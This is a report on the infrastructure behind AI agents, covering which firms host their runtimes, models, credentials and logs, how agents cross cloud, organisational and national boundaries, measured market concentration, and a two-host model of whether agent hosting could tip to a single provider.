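# Where AI agents run: fragmentation across clouds, organisations and countries, the prospects for consolidation, and portable verification

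## What it means for an agent to run somewhere

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process documents and, increasingly, deal with other companies. Unlike a program on a laptop, an agent may run in several places at once, because the model, the software around it, its tools and its passwords can each belong to a different firm in a different country. It is unclear whether one company or authority will control most of this activity or whether it will stay spread over many. Either way, firms will need to check what other firms' agents are and what they did, often without access to the machines.

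### The parts of a running agent

A large language model takes in text and returns text. On its own, it keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot access a database. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) therefore argues that a model is not an agent without other software to supply at least a memory and some tools. That software is the runtime. Much of the literature calls it the "harness", but some writers divide it in two. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes a harness, which runs the model in a loop, from a scaffold, which gives the model its tools and memory. Gertler and colleagues drop the distinction because working systems keep rebuilding the scaffold as they run, and this report uses "runtime" to cover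 both.

In each turn of the loop, the runtime assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, its history and any data the task needs, and sends it to the model. The model returns text, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a stock level. If it does, the runtime checks the request against the agent's permissions, obtains the credential the tool requires, makes the call, adds the result to the stored state and calls the model again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the reasoning to the model and everything else, including logging every step, to the runtime. The runtime's operator can therefore keep the fullest record of what the agent did, while the model's provider sees at most the text that passes through the model.

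The runtime also changes what the agent can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile-coding tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% under one runtime and 12% under another. The sixfold ratio deserves little weight because the gap is only five tasks and the test did not equalise computing effort. Still, other comparisons they collect also show performance varying with the runtime, and a model's name is not enough to identify an agent.

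A running agent has five parts that matter here: model, runtime, tools, stored state and credentials. Cloud companies already sell them separately. AWS's *What is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore?* lists the runtime, memory, identity, tool access, logging and payments as services that a customer can use together or one at a time. A customer could run the agent's loop on Amazon's machines, call a model from OpenAI or Google, use Okta or Microsoft for identity, and pay from a Coinbase or Stripe wallet. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025) names Datadog, Dynatrace and Langfuse among the outside monitoring services that can receive the logs.

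Anthropic arrived at a similar separation after first putting every part of an agent into one container (an isolated package of software with its own files), as its *Scaling Managed Agents* recounts. When the container failed, the session was lost. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their own private cloud had to connect their network to Anthropic's or run Anthropic's runtime themselves. The engineers then separated the loop, the session log and the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent runs code and edits files). They could now replace each part without disturbing the others, and the sandbox could run in the customer's cloud while the loop stayed with Anthropic. Credentials for custom tools stay in a vault, and a proxy fetches them so that the runtime never handles them. The session log stays with Anthropic when a customer buys this service. It holds every model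 call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*.

These are vendors' descriptions of their own products. They show that a customer can spread an agent across half a dozen companies, but not how many customers do.

### Four boundaries

An agent is thus distinct from the machine it runs on. The network engineers Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their white paper *Agentic Communication Networks* that one agent may run across several devices, move between a cloud and a local machine, and act for different people under different authority. A network address captures none of this. It is more useful to ask which boundaries the agent's work crosses, and four of them matter.

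A cloud boundary separates machines run by different hosts. Within one host's systems, a single identity service and a single logging system can cover everything. Neither works beyond that host's systems unless someone connects the two sides.

An organisation boundary separates bodies that each have their own authority to set an agent's permissions and open its logs. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" broadly to mean any unit of governing authority, down to a team, so this boundary can fall within a single company.

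A jurisdiction boundary lies where a different state's law can apply to the data, the machines or the firm that runs them. The building and its owner may be subject to different states' laws, as when an American company owns a data centre in Germany.

A commercial boundary lies where one contract ends and another begins, or where there is no contract at all. A manufacturer has contracts with its own cloud provider and its supplier, but not with the supplier's cloud provider. If that provider loses a log, the manufacturer can complain only to the supplier.

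An agent can cross any of the four boundaries without crossing all the others. A firm that moves its agent from a cloud's Frankfurt data centres to the same cloud's data centres in Virginia crosses only the jurisdiction boundary. Two customers of one cloud who trade with each other cross the organisation and commercial boundaries but stay on the same host.

### A purchase, step by step

In this invented example, a German pump manufacturer has a purchasing agent. The agent's runtime and its model, which comes from a US laboratory, both run in cloud A's Frankfurt region. The agent orders bearings from an Indian supplier, whose sales agent runs on cloud B. A separate payment company transfers the money. The example is slightly ahead of practice, because Reid and colleagues report that agents already negotiate with suppliers on Walmart's behalf, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

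| Step | Who can see and log it | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime reads the stock records and builds a prompt | The manufacturer; cloud A, as far as its contract and technical safeguards allow | The supplier and the payment company see nothing |
| The model proposes a quantity and a supplier | The manufacturer, through the runtime's log; cloud A, within the same limits; the laboratory only if the arrangement passes it the data | The supplier never learns which alternatives the model weighed |
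| The runtime obtains a credential and sends a request to the sales agent | The manufacturer and the supplier each log the message; each cloud can log its own end of the connection | Neither firm sees the other's permissions |
| The sales agent checks prices and makes an offer | The supplier; cloud B and the provider of the supplier's model, within their own contracts | The manufacturer sees the offer and not how the agent reached it |
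| A manager approves the order | The manufacturer | The supplier sees only an acceptance |
| The payment company transfers the money | The payment company, the manufacturer and the supplier | The payment company sees parties and amount, not the negotiation |

Nobody has the whole record. The manufacturer has the largest part, but it is missing the fourth step, where the supplier's agent decided on its price. Reid and colleagues call this condition cross-organisational opacity, in which each side keeps its own logs, identity system and monitoring, and these do not combine by default. Small changes in the arrangement also change who holds the record. If the manufacturer bought a ready-made agent service from the laboratory, the laboratory would hold the log of the first three steps. If the manufacturer used an outside monitoring firm, that firm would hold a copy too.

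The third step is awkward because it crosses all four boundaries at once. Suppose the bearings arrive late because the manufacturer's agent entered a delivery date in the order's "deadline" field and the supplier's agent treated it as a dispatch date. Reid and colleagues use the same word to show how two agents can share a message format and still differ on what a field means. Both logs would be accurate, but they would not settle the dispute. The manufacturer also could not simply undo the order. Once an agent has committed its operator to another firm, the operator has to rely on that firm's cooperation, the contract or the courts, all of which work at human speed.

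The payment step is further along. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank each recognise that an agent made the purchase, as Reid and colleagues describe. This does not establish whether the agent bought the right thing.

### Four meanings of "a single network"

People who predict that agents will end up on one network could mean at least four things, and the outcome of the purchase is different for each meaning.

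Running in the same place could mean sharing a host. If a supplier moved its sales agent to cloud A, where the buyer's agent already runs, a single company would run the machines on both sides of the deal and could shut down either agent. The buyer and supplier would still be separate organisations under different legal systems, and neither would gain a right to read the other's logs.

They could mean one control layer, a service that registers agents, sets their permissions and logs their actions, possibly across several hosts. Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a link between its Agent 365 registry and agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds. According to Microsoft's documentation, the registry also links to Salesforce and Databricks, but it can manage agents only through actions that each outside platform's programming interface supports. Microsoft's customer can therefore suspend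 an agent on Amazon's machines only if Amazon provides a way to do so. AWS also has a registry that lists agents on other clouds and on customers' own premises. The manufacturer could well choose one control layer for all of its agents while the supplier chooses a competitor's. A single network in this sense would require most operators to pick the same control layer and give it real powers. Gertler and colleagues warn that two products can both be called a "control layer" and grant very different authority.

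A third possibility is a single admission authority, a body that decides which agents may interact at all. Li and colleagues propose a directory that would give each agent a unique identifier, track its status, and suspend or remove agents that are compromised or break the rules. They describe the result as a "controlled entry point". If one body ran that directory and removed the supplier's agent, the sale would stop, even though both clouds were working and the body owned neither. The proposal does not require a single authority, since its candidate technologies include decentralised identifiers, which many independent parties can issue. The amount of control depends on who may issue identifiers and who may revoke them.

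Lastly, they could mean one common protocol, a shared format for messages. Two candidates are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which runtimes use to reach tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to reach one another. A common protocol would make the purchase easier to set up, but it would give nobody the power to read the order, block it or switch off an agent. The maintainers of a protocol have some influence over what others can build, but thousands of separate organisations run mail servers using email's common protocol.

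Only the first three concentrate control. When the question is who holds power over agents, a single network means one body that controls the execution of most agents, as their host or through a control layer, or controls the admission of most agents to interaction. Everyone could agree on one protocol while agents ran on any number of hosts and no such body existed.

### Three tiers of governance

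Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. Boundaries show where an agent's work passes from one side to the other, but not which rules the two sides share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system, and trust rests on knowing where each agent came from. The manufacturer's purchasing agent fits this category as long as it deals only with the manufacturer's other agents, such as one that forecasts demand. The laboratory and cloud A do not change this, because Reid and colleagues treat an organisation and the vendor that runs its agent or model as jointly deploying one agent. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it is less satisfying as an account of evidence, since the manufacturer still has to trust what cloud A reports about what ran on its machines.

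The order to the Indian supplier falls under federated governance if a standing agreement covers it. Under this arrangement, several organisations accept a common framework, but each continues to govern its own agents. They either negotiate the framework themselves or take it from a mediating party such as a marketplace. The framework can define "deadline", require joint tests and name an arbitrator. Reid and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a procurement agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. They class the two sides' interests as divergent because both want a deal, but on different terms.

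Now suppose the usual supplier is out of stock and the agent finds another in a public directory, with no contract in place. This is an open environment, which Reid and colleagues describe as one with no central governing authority, where any rules come from standards that participants adopt voluntarily. They advise companies to assume that any counterparty there may be hostile. They list agent payments as an example of what already works in such settings, so the payment company could give the agent and the new supplier a limited basis for dealing with each other, even if they share no other agreement.

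Reid and colleagues say that a company enters a higher tier by its own choice of where to deploy, but this fits poorly with their own caution about suppliers. Suppose the manufacturer built its agent to deal with a supplier's human sales clerk. If the supplier then replaces the clerk with an agent, the manufacturer becomes part of a system that it does not fully govern, without having decided to and perhaps without knowing.

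The Gradient Institute's framework describes trust in an open environment as "verified or absent". Verification means checking claims about which agent is acting, for whom, under what authority and on what software, and about what it did. The party that must decide whether to believe such a claim is the relying party. In the purchase, that is often the supplier, which wants to know whether the agent may commit the manufacturer to an order of this size. It could ask cloud A, but cloud A might not answer a firm that is not its customer. With portable verification, the supplier would not have to ask, because it could check evidence that stays valid outside the host that produced it, such as a signed mandate that names the manufacturer, the spending limit and the expiry date. A mandate would cover the agent's authority but would not identify its software. To identify the software, Gertler and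 colleagues propose a portable record of which model ran in which runtime, with the changes made along the way, because configurations can change between runs and even during one, so an agent that the supplier checked on Monday may have different tools and wider permissions by Tuesday.

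## Where agents run today, measured layer by layer

An agent's parts can belong to different firms, so each layer has its own degree of concentration. For example, the drug company Novo Nordisk drafts clinical documents with a system built on Anthropic's Claude models, Amazon's Bedrock service and a MongoDB database, according to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*. A count of hosts would put this system under Amazon, a count of models under Anthropic and a count of operators under Novo Nordisk. The data are good for clouds, patchy for models, and poor for both the platforms that supply agents and the organisations that use them.

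### Cloud infrastructure

The market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimates that businesses spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26% of this spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. ChannelNews (2026) gives Synergy's estimates of the next five firms' shares, each 4% or less.

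The usual way to reduce such a list to one number is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market split evenly among ten firms scores 1,000.

| Firm | Share of spending, Q3 2026 (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
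| Oracle | 4 | 16 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 2 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | **76** | **1,342** |

The other 24% of the market adds little to the concentration score. Synergy lists a dozen firms at about 1% each, including OpenAI, IBM and Huawei, which together add 12 points. Even smaller firms add at most about another 12. Rounding in the published shares would change the score by less than 80 points either way. A market of seven or eight equal firms would have about the same score.

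The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* classes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure falls in the first band. But these thresholds come from merger review, and the department's *Guideline 1* applies them to shares within a "relevant market", roughly the products a buyer can choose between. Worldwide cloud spending is probably too broad to be such a market. Half of the dozen firms with a 1% share are Chinese, and a German manufacturer is unlikely to consider China Unicom for hosting a purchasing agent in Frankfurt. A particular buyer's market may well be more concentrated than the worldwide market.

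Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026) put the three leaders' combined share at 63% in the first quarter of 2026, and Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) put it at 63% again in the second. Their third-quarter shares add up to 61%, the same as in the third quarter of 2023, before the slow rise to 63% described in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Some of the drop may be rounding. The leaders' contribution to the index fell more clearly, from 1,421 points in the first quarter to 1,293 in the third. AWS lost three percentage points of share over the year while Google gained three, and a shift from the largest firm to the third-largest lowers the sum of squares. AWS lost share even though it grew by 39%, because the market grew faster.

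Estimates of cloud market share differ between analysts. For the third quarter of 2025, Synergy gave AWS 29%, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Omdia gave AWS 32% and Microsoft 22%, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cloud market grows 25 per cent as enterprises move beyond AI pilots* (2025), and Google 11%, according to its release on Business Wire. The squares of the three shares add up to 1,629 points on Omdia's figures and 1,410 on Synergy's. A fourth firm would need about 13% of the market to lift Omdia's total past 1,800, the top of the middle band, and Synergy finds no firm outside the top three with half that share. The market therefore stays in the middle band on either set of figures, but much closer to the top of it on Omdia's.

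### Why cloud spending is a poor proxy

None of these figures measures agents. Synergy's total covers rented machines, managed platforms and private clouds that a provider hosts, whatever customers use them for. AI-specific services make up about a third of that total, and they include training models and answering chatbot queries.

The AI part of the market also has a different set of suppliers. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, had 5% of the whole market in the first quarter of 2026 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to Synergy data reported by Computer Weekly. If agents run where AI spending goes, the machines they run on may be less concentrated among a few suppliers than the market as a whole.

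Much computing doesn't appear in cloud revenue. Roy Illsley, Omdia's chief analyst, estimated that 36% of all workloads ran in clouds in 2025 and an equal share ran on companies' own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*.

Spending is also a poor measure of where an agent's loop runs. The runtime mostly waits for the model and needs little computing power, while the model needs expensive chips. If a company keeps the runtime on its own server and calls a model in Google's cloud, nearly all the cloud spending goes to Google. Someone using spending data to locate the agent would therefore look to Google, but the company holds the log they would need to check it.

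The layers also overlap. Synergy counts Anthropic as a separate provider with 2% of the market, while Omdia partly credits AWS's growth to demand from its partnership with Anthropic. An agent service bought from Anthropic may therefore run on Amazon's machines, but the index treats the two companies as independent competitors.

### Models

The best independent evidence on model use comes from the logs of OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to more than 400 models from competing makers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) used these logs to study share prices and also reported how concentrated model use was. The logs run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 380 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They record paid requests, so the data don't rely on memory or estimates. Requests in which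 the model called an outside tool are the closest measure of agent work in the logs, and their share of tokens grew from almost zero to about half.

Model makers are much more concentrated when measured by dollars than by tokens. At the end of the period, the concentration index was 1,117 by tokens, about what nine equal firms would produce, and 3,436 by dollars, about what three would produce. Since the start of 2024, the token index has fallen 26% and the dollar index has risen 72%. Cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably account for much of the gap. They handled 48% of the tokens in the final week but earned 15% of the money.

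Turnover is lower among the most-used model makers than among the most-used models. Over 12 weeks, an average of 35% of the ten most-used models by tokens stayed in the top ten, compared with 85% of the ten most-used makers.

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens, and they think it overrepresents developers and sophisticated users. A bank that buys directly from one laboratory, for example, does not appear in its logs. OpenRouter's own study, *State of AI* (2026), nevertheless describes its traffic as a "representative cross-section" of model use.

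Their own estimate of world use shows how unrepresentative the sample could be. They cite Google's disclosure that it processes 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month and estimate the world total at roughly 5 to 7 quadrillion. If both numbers are right, Google alone handles between 46% and 64% of all tokens, and the world index by tokens would exceed 2,000 whatever the other shares were. Google's figure is not limited to agents, so it does not show how concentrated models are in agent work, but it does make the sample's index of 1,117 hard to generalise.

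OpenRouter is built for switching between models, and seven in ten of its accounts use two or more providers. But only 35.8% of the applications in the logs used two or more models in the latest month, a slightly smaller share than at the start of 2025, and the median application sent every token to a single model. People seem to try many models before building an application on one.

A maker's share also differs from a host's share, because any company with suitable chips can serve an open-weight model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied such services in the last quarter of 2025 using data from AI Ping, which monitors them. A provider that listed many models did not necessarily have customers for them. Listed prices varied less between hosts than speed, error handling or the amount of text a model would accept. Someone who knows which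 open-weight model an agent uses therefore still can't tell who runs the model or exactly how it will behave.

### Agent platforms

A company often stands between the model and the operator, either selling the agent ready-made or providing the service on which customers build it. Market share figures comparable to Synergy's do not seem to exist for this layer. Surveys cover how organisations obtain their agents, but not each supplier's share.

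Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* reports that, on average, 36% of an organisation's agents are prebuilt, 34% are embedded in larger business platforms and 30% are custom-built in-house. Salesforce and the research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 1,050 IT leaders in nine markets in October and November 2025, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. On these figures, outside companies supply about 70% of the agents in large organisations.

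At about the same time, Anthropic and the research firm Material surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States. They counted organisations, whereas Salesforce counted agents. They found that 47% of organisations combined prebuilt and custom components, 21% relied entirely on prebuilt agents and 20% built their own. Anthropic and Salesforce both sell the kind of product they asked about, but their results are consistent, since most organisations buy at least some of what they use.

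A supplier that sells a finished agent often chooses the model and the host as well, so counting a company's suppliers doesn't show how many hosts it depends on. A company with agents from six suppliers might depend on six hosts it didn't choose, or on only one if all six suppliers rent from AWS.

Reid and colleagues name Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and OpenAI's Presence among the products on sale, alongside products from specialists such as makers of customer-service agents. They think the big office suites matter disproportionately, because a supplier that adds agents to everyday software puts them in front of non-technical staff by default. That would favour a few very large suppliers. This is an informed impression, and they give no figures for it.

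### Environments and users' own machines

Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* found that 79% of organisations run agents in two or more environments, which suggests that agents are widely spread. Docker sells software for running programs in containers, which appeals to customers largely because it makes programs easy to move between environments. The 805 respondents came from an online panel in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. All of them influenced IT purchases and had said they could explain "agentic AI" to a colleague. Docker doesn't say when the survey took place, though the report refers to 2025 as the current year. It does say that the sample reflects the leading edge of adoption and that no margin of error can apply.

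The larger problem is that "environment" here means a type of platform. The options included virtual machines in a public cloud (51%), edge devices and embedded systems (42%) and clusters managed with Kubernetes (43%), software that spreads containers over many machines. A company could run both virtual machines and Kubernetes entirely inside AWS, a combination Docker names as common, and count towards the 79% while using only one cloud. Another common combination, a company's own premises plus a cloud, does involve two hosts. Docker describes the overall result as multi-cloud, although the 79% does not measure how many clouds companies use.

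Docker also found that 98% of organisations used more than one model in their agents, whereas about a third of applications in the OpenRouter logs did. Part of the difference may be that an organisation with five single-model agents would count as using more than one model. The logs are better evidence of what a single application does, because they record use directly.

Data on agents that run on users' own machines are even more limited. In Docker's survey, 24% of organisations ran agents locally, and 61% combined cloud-hosted models with local ones. The chart labels the 24% as "local only", which cannot be true if 79% use two or more environments, since that leaves at most 21%. Docker's respondents are also likely to run software on their own laptops, so the survey may overstate local use.

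Reid and colleagues also describe agents run outside companies, such as OpenClaw and Hermes, general-purpose agents that consumers can set up without asking a risk or compliance department. They report that such agents have begun to appear as "users" of companies' customer services. They do not say how many there are, and the number can't be estimated from cloud revenue because a runtime on a home computer isn't hosted in a cloud.

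### Operators, and what they call an agent

There is no sign of concentration among operators, but estimates of their number vary widely. The most recent large survey, by McKinsey, had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries in May and June 2026. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) reports that McKinsey counted only systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. McKinsey's results are much lower than the vendors'.

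| Source | What respondents reported | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Most or all teams have adopted agents | 83% |
| Docker | Agents are in production | 60% |
| Anthropic | Agents handle workflows with several stages | 57% |
| McKinsey, in IDM | A large organisation is scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| McKinsey, in IDM | A smaller organisation is doing so | 22% |
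| Anthropic | Agents handle processes that span several teams or functions | 16% |
| McKinsey, in IDM | Agents are scaling in IT, the leading function | 12% |
| McKinsey, in IDM | Agents are scaling in supply chain or inventory management | 5% |

These figures come from different people answering different questions, so they can differ without being wrong. "Scaling" an agent is a higher bar than having one in production. Wording matters even within one survey. McKinsey found that 10% of respondents were scaling agents in software engineering, but about 20% were scaling software coding agents.

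A good share of what companies call agents would not meet the definition used here. Salesforce's examples include tools that schedule meetings and send follow-ups. In Anthropic's survey, 43% of organisations did not report using agents for multi-stage work, so they either used them for simpler tasks or not at all. Even in coding, where agents are strongest, only 42% trusted them to lead development work under human oversight.

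Reid and colleagues heard much the same from people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026. They describe two dominant patterns. Companies use agents internally for work that a person can review or a test can verify, such as code and research, and they give customer-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering queries from a handbook. Some of these systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time.

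Deliberate connections between agents were rare, except among coding agents, which start temporary worker agents for parts of a task. The consultations found no organisation that had intentionally linked different agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. Agents belonging to different employees can also interact by accident in a shared document or calendar.

Salesforce's survey seems to contradict this. Its respondents said that half of their agents worked in isolation, which implies that the other half belonged to multi-agent systems. Reid and colleagues thank only ten people for the consultations, too few to establish a percentage. But Reid and colleagues could ask how a system was built, while an IT leader filling in an online form might count any hand-off between two tools as a multi-agent system. Salesforce also sells software for connecting agents, so it has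 an interest in the answer. The consultations are the better guide to what companies build on purpose, though they don't show how common the exceptions are. Anthropic's 16% need not conflict with the consultations, because a single agent can serve a process that spans three departments.

For now, then, most company agents probably work under one organisation's authority, even where that organisation rents every part of them.

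We found no census of agents, and it is unclear what one would count. Reid and colleagues treat each running copy of an agent as a separate agent with its own context. Salesforce's average of 12 agents per organisation could mean 12 designs, possibly with thousands of copies running at once. A host can count containers, a laboratory can count calls to its models and a platform can count its own customers, but none of them can count every agent.

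According to the available evidence, three companies hold about 61% of the cloud infrastructure market, while a large minority of organisations and an unknown number of consumers run agents on that infrastructure or outside it. The platforms between the infrastructure and these users are the least measured layer, although a control layer that covered most agents would have to emerge there.

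## Why agent execution could concentrate in a few hosts

Three companies already hold about 61% of the cloud infrastructure market, and several forces could draw agents towards them or a few successors. Large hosts have lower costs, and a host may become more useful as more operators join it. Agents work best close to the data they read, and they build up memories that are awkward to move. Hosts also sell identity, security and billing together with computing. These forces act on different parts of an agent, so one part may become concentrated in a few hosts while the others stay spread out.

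### Economies of scale

A large host can spread fixed costs, such as chip design, over many customers and share spare machines among them. Sharing matters for agents because their demand for computing is uneven. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said at the company's annual conference in December 2026 that agents tolerate less delay than ordinary software and cause sudden peaks in traffic (El Español, *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA*, 2026).

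Suppose each customer's agents need 10 machines on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a host keeps enough machines to cover demand two standard deviations above the average. A company that hosts only its own agents needs 30 machines. If customers' peaks are independent, the standard deviation of their total demand grows only with the square root of the number of customers. A host with 100 such customers needs 1,200 machines, or 12 per customer. With 10,000 customers, it needs 102,000, or 10.2 per customer.

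Most of the saving from pooling therefore comes from the first hundred customers. Pooling gives a company a reason to rent machines, but little reason to prefer the largest host to a medium-sized one. The saving is also smaller if everyone's agents are busy at the same time, such as at the start of the working day.

Chips are a stronger reason to think large hosts have an advantage. AWS designs its own chips and uses them as the basis for its cost estimates for Ergo, its new model for agents. But customers can also run Ergo on their own servers, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026). Cheaper chips would mostly lower the cost of running the model, because the runtime needs little computing power. A few large hosts could therefore end up serving most models while runtimes stay scattered.

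Shortages may strengthen the large hosts, because bulk buyers usually do better in them. Garman said that the cost of running infrastructure on a company's own premises has almost tripled and that processors and memory are running out, although he was also trying to persuade companies to rent.

### Network effects

A service has network effects if it becomes more valuable to each user as others join. If all the pump manufacturer's suppliers ran their sales agents on cloud A, the manufacturer's purchasing agent could find them in one directory and recognise their identities without extra work.

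Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the network effects of a large stock of listings and past transactions to protect a platform much less if agents could do routine work at almost no cost. A seller's agent can list the same goods on several platforms and keep the prices the same, while a buyer's agent searches them all. Records of past disputes, incidents and audits are a more lasting advantage, because each settled case makes the next one easier to judge.

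Only genuine activity adds to this second advantage. A platform's verified scale is ρN, where N is the number of participants and ρ is the share it has authenticated. A platform with a million accounts, 20% of them authenticated, has a verified scale of 200,000. A smaller rival with 400,000 accounts, 90% of them authenticated, has a verified scale of 360,000. Agents can easily create accounts, so they can raise N without raising ρN.

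Some networks also depend on shared expectations that nobody can copy. Catalini and colleagues give the example of Bitcoin. Anyone can copy its code, but the value stays with the version that everyone treats as the real one.

Their argument is theoretical and concerns platforms in general. Network effects are probably weak for agent hosts now, because most company agents seem to deal only with their own organisation's systems. Network effects would grow if agents started to trade with one another in large numbers.

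### Data and accumulated state

An agent that reads thousands of company records has a reason to run near them. AWS is trying to strengthen that reason with a service called Context, which builds a graph of what a company's data means. Context connects AWS's own databases with outside tools such as Microsoft's SharePoint, and different agents can query the graph with permission. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* describes an AWS demonstration in which an agent with Context found nine invoices that were about to become overdue, while an agent without it found eight and used more than four times as many tokens. The article also reports that AWS will create and store these graphs for free across its supported databases. One example chosen by the vendor is weak evidence of better performance, but offering the graphs for free shows that AWS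 wants customers to build them on AWS.

According to Gartner's *From AI Tools to Agentic Systems*, Google lets agents read data in other clouds without copying it, which reduces the advantage of running next to the data. Gartner adds that agents then depend more on accurate descriptions of what the data mean. A company might therefore be able to leave its records where they are but still depend on the host that holds its definitions of terms such as "overdue invoice".

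Agents also accumulate state of their own. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents, nearly all built for coding. OpenAI's Codex runs a background agent that extracts useful facts from past sessions and combines them into a lasting memory. Hermes, from Nous Research, writes and corrects its own instructions for tasks it has completed. After a year of work, such an agent may be more useful to its operator than a fresh copy running the same model. That ties the operator to a host only if the host keeps the memory and won't release it in a usable form.

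### Bundled identity, security and billing

A company that runs agents has to know which agent made a request, what it may do and who pays. Hosts increasingly sell the services that track this together. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*, AWS now offers an identity for every agent and sub-agent. Its Bedrock Gateway links each request to a person or an application, applies a budget, and can block the request before it reaches a model.

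The customer could assemble the same functions from several suppliers, but each extra supplier adds a contract, a security review and a connection to maintain. Microsoft (2025) appeals to the preference for fewer suppliers when it presents Agent 365, its control layer, as the "next evolution of the existing systems that already run your enterprise". Agents built with Microsoft's own tools join Agent 365 automatically, while agents built with other tools need further work.

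Large companies can resist the bundle. Delta Air Lines built its own gateway, which can cut off an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Delta still took its first agent from plan to production in two months. A pump manufacturer with a small IT department might not manage this. Gartner advises companies to keep the ability to run agents on at least one other large cloud through 2027, so that they can leave their main provider or credibly threaten to.

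### A model with two hosts

Whether these forces lead to one dominant host depends on how strong they are relative to the differences between customers' needs. A simple model of this balance uses three quantities: b is the strength of network effects, t is how strongly customers' needs differ, and c is the compatibility between hosts, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

Imagine operators spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with host A at one end and host B at the other. An operator at position x loses tx in convenience by choosing A and t(1 − x) by choosing B. If A's current share is s, its users get a network benefit of b[s + c(1 − s)], because compatibility gives them part of the benefit of B's users too. B's users get b[(1 − s) + cs]. At equal prices, the operator who is indifferent between the two hosts sits at

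x = 1/2 + [b(1 − c)/t] × (s − 1/2).

Everyone to the left chooses A, so x is A's share in the next round. A's lead is multiplied each round by the fraction in square brackets. If the fraction is below 1, which is true exactly when t exceeds b(1 − c), the lead shrinks and both hosts survive. If it is above 1, the lead grows until A has the whole market.

| Case | Multiplier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
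|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b/t = 0.5, c = 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 55% | 52.5% | 51.3% | 50% |
| b/t = 2, c = 0 | 2 | 60% | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| b/t = 2, c = 0.6 | 0.8 | 60% | 58% | 56.4% | 55.1% | 50% |

In the second case, even a 51% share would grow to the whole market in six rounds, so a small early accident could decide the winner. In the third case, the network effects are just as strong, but compatibility stops the market from tipping. When b/t is 2, any c above 0.5 prevents tipping.

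*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites Katz and Shapiro (1985) for the result that network effects can make concentration reinforce itself. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. The leading host therefore has some influence over c and a motive to keep it low. Farrell and Saloner (1985) showed that users can stay with an inferior standard because none of them is sure that the others would follow to a better one. The two-host model simplifies this work and does not come from either 1985 paper.

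The model assumes that both hosts charge the same price, offer the same quality and can serve everyone. Each operator uses one host, reconsiders the choice every round, moves at no cost and looks only at the latest shares. Several of these assumptions make it too easy for the market to tip to one host. A trailing host could cut its price, and a leader short of chips couldn't take every customer. Multihoming also weakens the effect, since an operator using both hosts can reach both sets of users. On the other hand, if all operators expected host A to win, they might all choose it even when the shares started equal.

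Nobody seems to have published estimates of b or t for agent hosts. A German manufacturer, a hospital and a game studio have different needs, which suggests that t is substantial, and the limited dealings between organisations suggest that b is low. If these guesses are right, the market would not tip now, but this could change as agents deal with one another more often.

### Closed platforms and an open web of agents

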